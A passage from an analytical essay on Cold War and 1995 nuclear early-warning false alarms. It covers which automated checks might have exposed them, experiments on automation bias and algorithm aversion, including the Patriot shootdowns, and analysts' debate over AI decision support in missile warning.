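In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69, which raised the daily average from about four conferences to about twelve. Podvig's blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) gives rounded figures of 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year, with fewer than 100 judged potentially threatening. Those figures fit 1979, but the first half of 1980 alone exceeded 2,000 conferences, and potentially threatening cases were occurring at a rate of nearly 140 a year. Over the 18 months, four alarms reached the level of a threat assessment.

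A learning program would have had plenty of ordinary events to train on. The American satellites also compared each infrared signal with those of Soviet missiles they had detected before. But Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD kept no records before June 1980 of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought these occurred two or three times a year. A program trained on NORAD's records would have learned about odd signals from the atmosphere and the ground, but not about broken equipment.

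### The Moon in 1960

*Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's account of a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American radar in Greenland reported several missiles coming from Siberia. The alarm reached level 5, which meant a 99.9% likelihood of an attack. NORAD's deputy commander, Slemon, doubted it because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He also knew that the radar had been operational for only four days.

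The displays gave him another reason for doubt. The system was reporting an almost certain attack, so ellipses should have appeared on a map of North America and begun to shrink around the targets. But the map stayed empty, and so did the indicator of minutes to impact.

The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives the same cause, citing an official history. The radar was designed to detect objects up to about 4,800 kilometres away. An echo from that distance returns in 0.03 seconds, while an echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. When a radar sends out regular pulses, the late echo of an old pulse can look like a prompt echo of a new one, which makes the Moon appear to be within the radar's intended range.

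The engineers could have allowed for this but had not. Any almanac gives the Moon's position, and the Moon is only half a degree wide, so a rule that marked echoes from its direction as suspect would have covered a tiny part of the sky for a short time each day, whereas the rule about the Sun that might have helped Oko would have covered hours. Varying the interval between pulses would have been better still, because a real missile's calculated distance stays the same when the interval changes, while the Moon's false distance jumps.

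The United States had no working system of warning satellites in 1960, so it could not get independent confirmation from space. But the alarm level immediately contradicted the blank map, and a program could have used that contradiction without any information about the Moon or Khrushchev.

### Simulated attacks in 1978 and 1979

A senior party official visited a Soviet early-warning radar in the Far East on 13 January 1978. According to Podvig, the unit's commander wanted to demonstrate the system and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data represented a missile attack from China. The radar site sent an alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the command centre of the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a similar error led the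 system to treat the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as real.

The United States had a similar false alarm on 9 November 1979. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, wrote in his memoir, however, that the reported number was first 250 missiles and then 2,200. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war took off without him.

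The NORAD false alarm happened while software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers. The software's output somehow passed into the regular warning display. People usually blame a training tape that someone loaded by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The size of the apparent attack would have misled a program that relied on it. Under the illustrative figures used earlier for Oko, 98% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms would involve more than five missiles, so a count of 1,400 would have raised the odds of a real attack about fivefold. The exercise was large because its designers were trying to imitate the attack that everyone expected.

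This is also a problem for machine learning. No recordings of a real nuclear attack exist, so engineers would probably have trained a classifier on examples from exercises. It would then have classified the simulation as a typical attack, and an anomaly detector trained on the same material would not have flagged it.

Forden and colleagues write that American leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw data from the warning satellites, which showed no launches. In their account, the exercise simulated all the signals of a massive first strike, so a fusion program that took its data from the contaminated computer could have found that the satellite and radar data agreed perfectly. To help, the program would have had to read each sensor's raw data before it reached that computer.

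Even a check that gave a clear result might have been harder to interpret on another day. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that a Soviet missile test could have coincided with one of these alarms. The satellites would then have detected a real launch, and the officers would have had to work out that it was not the one the alarm had reported.

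A cheaper safeguard would have been to put a mark on every simulated message that the display software could not drop, so that screens in both countries could have shown "exercise". *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reports that NORAD instead installed a separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million, so that nobody would need to test software on the live system.

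### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:25 in the morning on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. In his post, Podvig uses declassified documents, which disagree on some details, to reconstruct what happened next. At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the Strategic Air Command's screen cleared. At 2:31 it showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards a display, probably the same one, showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had already landed.

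Hart and Goldwater report that the officers recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a launch would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment ten minutes later. The senators accept the explanation that this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers that explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already called the information false. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off during the second conference, which ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

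A 1980 computer could have run all three of the officers' checks in a second. The warning satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data to the four command posts both directly and through NORAD, so a program at each post could have compared the two versions. Another program could have compared the totals at different posts. An even simpler check would have ruled out the 220 missiles that had supposedly landed already, because nobody had reported an explosion.

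The five-missile rule would have been useless, because it would have flagged the alarm as doubtful for 18 seconds and then stopped just as the missile count became implausibly high.

The cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, which explains 2, 200, 220 and 2,020. But on 28 May, six days before the main alarm, screens had shown 2,020 missiles at one post and 9,000 at another for about six seconds. When NORAD tried to reproduce the fault on 6 June, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the Pentagon's showed six. Podvig notes that a chip that inserts twos does not quite account for a six or a nine. A contractor's analysis identified the chip as the cause, but the secretary of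 defence told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

NORAD could make its repairs without knowing exactly why the chip had failed. It removed the number of missiles from the line-check message and gave its own staff a display of what was being sent to the other posts, which they could not see before. New programs traced each message to check that what went out matched what had gone in. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short number that the sender calculates from a message and the receiver calculates again. If the two results differ, the message has changed on the way. The check catches a fault only if the sender calculates the number before the message passes through the faulty part. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the crews.

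A contradiction shows that something is wrong with the equipment, but a real attack could begin before it is fixed. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data, but did not answer. A program that found a contradiction should therefore have marked the channel as unreliable and directed the officers to check the sensors, without cancelling the warning.

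Contradictions between systems do not always mean that one is faulty. In a later review, GAO found that computers at NORAD and other commands did not process data identically, so two working systems might give different answers about the same event. GAO also found that false events had continued despite the repairs.

### Alarms caused by real objects

In October 1979, March 1980 and January 1995, the radars detected real objects, and the error was in identifying them or predicting their paths.

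The National Security Archive reports that on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object in space for a missile from a submarine, which led to a threat assessment conference. The object was a spent rocket body in a low orbit, about to fall back to Earth. NORAD already had information about it, because it kept the catalogue of artificial objects in orbit and predicted where they would come down. A program could have compared the radar's track with that catalogue. The match might have been rough, since drag makes the last orbits of a falling object hard to predict, but it would have given the officers a likely explanation. The satellites should also have shown that nothing had been launched.

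On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. One at first appeared to be heading for the United States. Independent confirmation would not have exposed this false alarm, because the missiles were real and satellites and radars would both have detected them. The small number of missiles was a better clue, and a few more minutes of tracking would have been better still, because the range of possible landing points shrinks as a missile flies.

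The most famous case of this kind is Norwegian. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of the Russian radar at Olenegorsk, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Forden and colleagues explain how closely the rocket resembled an American Trident, a missile launched from submarines:

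- The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect them.
- The burnt-out third stage coasted into view behind the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage.
- The fourth stage then fired at a speed and height that matched a Trident's second stage, and the rocket dropped its nose cone where a Trident would.

They consider it nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected these signs. If so, the program worked as its builders intended, and checking more of the same features would have added support for the false alarm.

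An anomaly detector might have done better. The rocket was much larger than anything previously launched from Andøya, so a program that knew the site's history could have flagged it as new. But as with Oko, the flag could not have shown that the rocket was harmless. The most useful information was a notice that Norway had sent out in advance. Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar's operators. A program with a list of announced launches could have matched the rocket's place, time and direction to the notice within seconds. It would still have needed to track the rocket, since an attacker could announce a research flight and launch something else.

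The satellites showed that no missiles had left the American land-based fields, but they did not cover the oceans, so they could not rule out other submarine launches. Forden and colleagues think this gap may explain why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. How high the alarm went is still disputed. President Yeltsin claimed the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders, and Forden and colleagues' 2000 article describes him as directly involved. Podvig, a co-author, has since concluded that Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase during the incident, and cites some evidence that officials demonstrated it to him a day later.

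### Which checks would have worked

The table applies the clues to all eight alarms, including Petrov's. The last column adds the check that would have been easiest to program, a search for contradictions within the system's own output.

| Alarm | Reported attack | Too few missiles | Independent sensor | Known harmless cause | Contradictory output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, Moon | Several missiles | Unclear | No satellites available | Yes, from the Moon's position | Yes, no predicted targets |
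| January 1978, training data | Attack from China | Size not published | Only if another sensor covered the same route | Yes, if labelled as training | Unclear |
| October 1979, falling rocket body | A submarine launch | Probably | Yes | Yes, from the orbital catalogue | Unclear |
| November 1979, simulation | 1,400 missiles | No, suggests a real attack | Yes, from raw data | Yes, if labelled as a test | No, screens at several posts showed it |
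| March 1980, Soviet training launch | 4 missiles | Yes | No, the missiles were real | Only with advance notice | No |
| June 1980, faulty chip | 2, then 200, then 2,020 | Only for 18 seconds | Yes | No | Yes |
| September 1983, Oko | 5 missiles | Yes | Yes, once a missile should have been in radar range | Not before engineers understood it | Yes, the visual picture showed no launch |
| January 1995, research rocket | 1 missile | Yes, but risky | In part | Yes, from Norway's notice | No |

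Checking against independent sensors works best. It would have clearly shown four of the alarms to be false and might have helped with two more. It is also the safest check, because a real attack would have shown up on a second sensor as well.

The small-attack rule would have been right about Petrov's alarm, the Soviet training launch and the 1995 research rocket. It is also the check most likely to dismiss a real attack. That risk mattered most in 1995, when the Russians had reason to fear that a single missile might be meant to blind their radars. In November 1979 the rule would have wrongly suggested a real attack. Its success in 1983 is weak evidence of how well it would work in general.

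Filters for known causes look better in the table than they would have been in practice. Entries such as "the Moon's position" and "the orbital catalogue" were written after an investigation had found the cause. Before each alarm, someone would have had to think of that cause and connect the right information to the warning computer. The most general lesson for a programmer in 1983 would have come from June 1980, which showed the need to compare all outputs that should agree and tell the crew when they don't. Oko's visual picture and its computer classification were two such outputs.

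The list is biased toward alarms serious enough for someone to record or remember, and it leaves out the thousands that crews settled routinely. It is also small and mixed, so the totals in the table are not success rates for any future system.

### The repairs after 1983

The Soviet Union appears to have addressed Oko's weakness by adding a second viewpoint and a filter for the cause it had found. Forden and colleagues write that in 1984 the Soviets apparently began using a dedicated satellite over the eastern Atlantic to back up the others. Because it was in geostationary orbit, it always viewed the American missile fields from the same direction.

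The link with Petrov's alarm is partly an inference from the date. The same article says that satellites had occupied this position almost continuously since 1983, so the plan may have been older than the alarm. It also suggests that the need to watch the oceans for Tridents may have been a more important reason for the wider geostationary programme.

Whatever the motive, the satellite's position could have helped distinguish missiles from clouds. From Malmstrom, a satellite at 24 degrees west would have been almost due east and about 7 degrees below the horizon. The curve of the Earth would have hidden everything over the base up to a height of about 45 kilometres, including any cloud, but a rising missile would have come into view above that. If sunlit clouds over Malmstrom had triggered Oko again, this satellite could have seen five real missiles but not the clouds. This depends on the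 satellite's exact position, because at 30 degrees west the limit falls to about 8 kilometres and the satellite could see high clouds over the base.

Sunlight would also have interfered with the second satellite, but at a different time. At the hour of the alarm on 26 September 1983, the Sun would have been about 73 degrees from its line of sight past Malmstrom, compared with 46 degrees for an Oko satellite at the apogee Podvig describes. Around sunset in Montana, some five hours later, the Sun would have come within about 7 degrees. Clouds nearer to the satellite, at the visible edge of the Earth, might then have caused false detections. But the two satellites would rarely have been in poor light at the same time, and a program could have required their detections to agree.

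The other repair was the filter, which involved changes to hardware and software. Forden and colleagues do not describe how it worked, so there is no way to tell how many real launches it might have rejected.

These repairs are fairly strong evidence that the 1983 system lacked information. Neither repair needed a program that could reason about American strategy, as Petrov did. The new satellite provided data that a better program could not have extracted from one satellite's picture, and the filter was based on a cause that engineers seem to have understood only after the alarm.

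Machine learning could improve such filters today, but the public examples already discussed, Northrop Grumman's software and the Chinese library of false-alarm sources, do not show that a warning crew relies on it. Both are meant to sort what a satellite detects, so they might have helped with an alarm like Petrov's but not with those of January 1978, November 1979 and June 1980, when the false data entered the system downstream of the sensors.

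## Whether operators would have deferred to a confident machine

Better filters and extra satellites would have changed what appeared on Petrov's screen, but an officer would still have had to decide whether to believe it. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because Oko was new and he knew its faults. A more capable program with a longer record might have raised the same false alarm without giving him that reason to doubt it. Experiments and one well-documented weapon system suggest how an officer might then have responded.

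### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence weighs against it. It can cause an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, or an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong alert. Reporting Oko's false alarm as a real attack would have been an error of commission.

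Automation bias means trusting a machine more than its record and the other evidence justify. Trusting a reliable machine is not a mistake in itself, but in nuclear warning it is hard to tell how much trust is justified.

The simplest explanation for the bias is that checking takes effort, so people accept the machine's answer without examining the evidence. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Stress and time pressure also leave less attention for checking. Chatham House warns that it is difficult to understand how a neural network reached its answer, so operators may lack the time or information to challenge it.

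Training does not necessarily prevent the bias. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight-simulator experiments in which participants used very good but imperfect automation. They tended to miss problems that the automation did not flag, and to trust it even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Horowitz and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when they saw each make mistakes. In early warning, this aversion could lead a crew to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

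The same operators may show both tendencies at different times. According to Horowitz and colleagues, people are slow to trust information from a machine, but once they believe it works, they become more willing to defer to it. Petrov doubted Oko when it was still in its first year.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that the ship's Aegis combat system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much. But Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. These accounts cannot both be right, so the shootdown is poor evidence that operators tend either to trust machines too much or to reject correct output.

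### An experiment modelled on Petrov's decision

The closest experiment to the 1983 alarm comes from an unpublished undergraduate thesis. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao describes a survey in which 113 people faced five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, participants could read 25 early-warning indicators for themselves. A low-risk indicator might report no abnormalities, while a high-risk one might describe a sudden near-silence in communications, possibly because the enemy was switching to secure channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike.

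One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated the assessments. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how accurate the assessments were. One group received assessments that were roughly right all four times, while the other received one that was wrong, giving an unreasonably high risk when the indicators were reassuring.

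In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

| Group | Participants who launched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| Adviser with four good assessments | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| Adviser with one earlier failure | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

Tao's summary gives only percentages, but these are the only counts that fit them and add up to 113 people. Because the groups are so small, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the difference between no adviser and a consistently good one runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. The consistently good adviser also raised people's own estimates of the risk, which makes it less likely that the difference in launches was due to chance.

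Most participants had little in common with a warning officer. Only 9% had a military affiliation, and 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. The Tao experiment also had no group with a human adviser. A confident human expert might have persuaded just as many people, so the experiment may have measured deference to advice in general.

Participants also had to choose whether to start a nuclear war to prevent an attack that had not begun, while Petrov had to report whether missiles were already in flight. Confirming an alarm is a smaller step than ordering a strike, particularly for an officer with several levels of command above him, so people might do it more readily.

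Tao gives reasons why the bias could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis. People would probably take more care, and senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under more stress, and they might have had years of good experience with the system instead of four short scenarios. A real system might also analyse thousands of indicators, more than anyone could read in the time available.

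Encouragingly, one failure by the adviser during training seems to have removed the bias. However, that failure was a false alarm, as was the adviser's warning in the final crisis, so participants had already seen the same kind of mistake. Because the final warning was false, the experiment also could not test whether they would have ignored a correct one. If one failure makes people dismiss the adviser altogether, they are less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to miss a real attack.

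Tao repeated the survey with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. Without an adviser, neither model launched in the final crisis. With the consistently good adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Larger experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Their paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, later appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *International Studies Quarterly*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly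 varied whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch, at an estimated 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People who got all five practice rounds wrong switched more than 25% of the time after an algorithm's advice, while those who got all five right switched 18% of the time.

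Petrov knew Oko's software far better than most officers did, so these results suggest that he was less likely to defer to it. The comparison is loose, because knowing about AI in general is different from knowing how one particular system fails. The figures also measure reliance, which is sensible when the advice is correct.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide. Cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with its advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey respondents. In the rounds where the algorithm was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets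 and 18.2% for the survey respondents, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct against 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. They suggest that military education and training in AI may explain it, but the experiment could not test this. The public had also taken the survey earlier, in 2022, when AI tools were less widely used.

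Both groups also rejected correct advice, in about 45% of rounds by the paper's count, which the researchers classify as algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to interpret because the count seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the person's first answer, and someone who keeps a correct answer then is not rejecting anything. If 702 people each completed five easier rounds and received an algorithm's advice in 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 rounds with such advice, close to the paper's count of 1,592. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the algorithm.

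These experiments may underestimate how strongly people respond to an alarm. Participants examined the aircraft and chose an answer before they received advice, so they already had their own judgement to defend. Petrov heard the siren first. He also had no guide for checking the answer in a few seconds.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend similar experiments with noncommissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. Those groups resemble Petrov more than cadets in their early twenties do.

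### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best field evidence comes from Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people by Horowitz and Kahn's count. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years and led the US Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

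In semi-automatic mode, Patriot could not fire until an operator authorised it, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley's early work had supported this caution, because the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control. The Army was very confident in Patriot after the war, despite anecdotal reports that it had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. It then assigned less experienced crews to the system and gave them less training.

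In 2003 the software classified the Tornado as a missile designed to attack radars, and the crew fired, which the rules allowed as self-defence. Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check the target again before the system fired. This safeguard failed in the F-18 incident. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F-18.

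The Tornado incident is the clearer example of automation bias, because the crew accepted a wrong classification. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In the F-18 incident, the officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Misplaced trust may have led him to prepare for a missile that did not exist, but the shot happened because he misunderstood how the system would respond.

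Hawley had warned about overreliance on Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so his account also vindicates his own advice. The warning still counts as evidence, because he predicted these kinds of errors more than a decade before they happened.

After the shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Tao likewise showed one group a failure, but Hawley's account is less encouraging. He writes that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met situations they had not seen or trained for. Seeing one failure may therefore help people recognise it again without preparing them for a different one. Nobody had taught Petrov's crew to recognise the cause of their alarm.

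An organisation's rules can also lead operators to trust a machine too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technologies differently, and that their choices about doctrine, training and certification can create automation bias.

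Soviet rules told the duty officer to go by the computer readouts, so an officer without any personal bias could have passed on the false alarm just by following the rules. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, attributing an error to the organisation if its procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

### How a longer record could have weakened Petrov's doubt

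If Oko had been in service for ten years without a serious false alarm, its true rate of such alarms could have been as high as about one every three years, by the 95% standard used earlier. That record would have justified more trust than nine months of service did, but considerable doubt would have remained.

The effect on the crew could have been greater than the numbers justified. Hawley writes that long periods of successful operation can make operators complacent, so they skip checks they would otherwise make. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ten years of service would also have been mostly ordinary nights, and a good record on those would have been a poor guide to how the system would handle a signal unlike any it had processed before.

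Petrov would still have had some reasons for doubt. Five missiles would still have been too few for the attack he expected, and the operators would still have seen no launch on their screens. In Tao's experiment, about two-thirds of the people with a consistently good adviser still declined to strike, so a trusted machine does not persuade everyone. But Petrov remembered the odds as 50-50, which left little margin. If a better record had merely doubled the odds of an attack, he would have put its probability at 67%.

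Kania argues that another officer in 1983 might have trusted the system, which fits Petrov's view of his colleagues. She also suggests that today's operators might be less willing to question a machine, because people increasingly rely on algorithms in daily life. The aircraft experiments only partly support this. People with a little familiarity with AI tended to rely on it more, but those with the most background relied on it less. The cadets also knew more about AI than the young public and followed fewer wrong answers. The effect of growing familiarity probably depends on whether operators learn how their system fails.

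A second program that agreed with Oko's could have weakened Petrov's doubt further, even if its agreement was only weak evidence of a launch. If both programs analysed the same satellite data, the second might confirm 95% of real launches but also repeat 90% of the first program's false alarms. Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06. An officer who thought it would repeat only 1% of those false alarms would use a ratio of 95 and become far too confident that the launch was real. None of the experiments described here tested two agreeing programs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

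A modern early-warning centre might give an image classifier the job of the operators whose picture contradicted the computer in 1983. If engineers trained the classifier on the same examples as the main program, it could make the same error, and the duty officer would lose the one report that disagreed.

### How a program could have strengthened his doubt

Petrov's instructions tied him to the readouts, so a program that withdrew the "highest" rating because the signal was unfamiliar would have given his doubt official support. An officer less independent than Petrov could then have reported the alarm as doubtful without breaking the rules.

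The West Point experiment gives some evidence that people respond to such information. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Among the young public, the figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A warning may therefore work best with people who have learned to take a system's testing into account. However, these descriptions applied to the adviser as a whole, and the experiment did not include a warning that one signal was unfamiliar.

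The display would also have affected how much operators deferred to the machine. Horowitz and colleagues point out that sirens and a large red screen help get an operator's attention but can worsen automation bias. A small note about uncertainty might have had little effect beside a screen flashing the word "launch".

If a warning accompanied most alarms, crews might stop noticing it, or they might learn to treat every marked alarm as false and dismiss a real attack. Crews would be more likely to notice a rare warning, but an anomaly detector can miss an unfamiliar signal. If it had missed the false alarm in 1983, Petrov would have seen the "highest" rating from a program that could mark doubtful signals and had not marked this one, and he would have found it harder to justify his doubt to headquarters.

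## What analysts conclude for AI decision support in early warning

Analysts disagree about whether AI would make early warning safer, and several cite Petrov's alarm as evidence. Very few want a machine to order a launch. The dispute is mainly about decision support, software that informs or advises the human who makes the decision.

### The case for using AI

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, review both sides of the debate. Optimists expect AI to make warning more accurate, which would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A program can also process far more data in a few minutes than a crew can. They think this speed will matter more as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond.

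Marion Messmer of Chatham House accepts part of this case. She writes that AI could recognise patterns faster than people, which would give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also suggests that better early-warning tools could offset some of the harm AI does to crisis management elsewhere, for example through disinformation.

The time a program could save depends on the cause of the delay. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, 24% of false alarms are still unresolved after five minutes. If software halved the average time crews need, that share would fall to 6%. This would be a real improvement for false alarms caused by broken circuits or stray test messages. It would have helped Petrov much less, because his crew's checks found no fault and radar could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, however fast the software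 was.

Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, on British members of parliament and the public, tested whether a threat to launch automatically is more believable than an ordinary one, not whether AI makes warning more accurate. The optimists' case therefore rests on general arguments and on results from related tasks, such as Northrop Grumman's claim about its missile-tracking software. Greater accuracy would also make the remaining false alarms harder to disbelieve.

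### The shortage of crisis data

Messmer thinks the lack of data is a serious obstacle. AI systems need many examples to learn from, but nuclear crises are rare, and each depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. A program trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one. She also says that neural networks' decisions are hard to explain, while rule-based programs give consistent, reproducible answers.

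Training data are much scarcer for predicting an attack than for detecting a launch. A program that detects missile plumes can learn from hundreds of real launches a year, because a test missile's plume looks much like an armed one's. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no data on reliable signs of an imminent nuclear first strike. A country preparing to strike first may also look like one preparing to retaliate against an attack it fears.

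During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN, from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It tracked the balance of American and Soviet power to predict when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's assessments reinforced the leaders' fears. A more advanced program given the same reports would have had the same problem.

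The best reply to Messmer is that people lack crisis data too. Neither Petrov nor the engineers who wrote Oko's rules had ever seen a nuclear attack. But Petrov could draw on knowledge from outside the warning system, such as his beliefs about how a war would start.

Crews can also find programs other than neural networks hard to understand. Oko's 1983 software was almost certainly not a neural network, yet nobody in the bunker could explain its result that night. The type of program matters more after an error, when engineers have to find the cause. They reportedly found it in Oko's case, but finding and correcting a similar fault in a neural network would probably be harder.

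Pessimists also worry about deliberate interference. Horowitz and colleagues warn that specially designed inputs can make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. An enemy could try to make a missile look like a cloud, for example. Hackers might also attack the software directly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which players could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that option launched a nuclear attack.

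### How people use the technology

Horowitz and colleagues conclude that automation can make nuclear operations safer or more dangerous, depending on where a country uses it, how it presents information and how it trains its crews. They expect a country's choices to depend on whether it thinks its weapons would survive a first strike. A country confident that they would can wait out a doubtful warning, while one that isn't will want to hear about every possible attack and may accept riskier automation. They cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missed attacks and American officials more about false alarms.

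Beyond its general point that everything depends on how a system is used, the paper warns that leaders will have almost no evidence of how one performs in a crisis. They therefore cannot know how far to trust it, however well it does in peacetime.

Podvig puts even less weight on the technology, arguing in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than whether the software uses AI. The American crews in June 1980 could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they still took a display of random numbers seriously. Their procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

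The fault came back on 6 June. By then everyone knew the system could produce false messages, but the Strategic Air Command again sent bomber crews to their aircraft and kept its alert going for about 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop is vital but guarantees little. He writes that an operator will not really help if they cannot work out that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

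Podvig's own example suggests that technology does matter. He imagines replacing the random numbers of June 1980 with a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI. A crew with doubts could telephone NORAD, but the call might not help if NORAD did not know how the program had produced the assessment. The random numbers were easy to disbelieve because they changed erratically, but a fluent explanation of an attack could be much more convincing. Better equipment can also remove an error, as the later backup satellites may have done for Oko. Podvig's argument is strongest against the idea that having a human present is enough, though the people involved in June 1980 did eventually reject every false report.

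### What one alarm can show

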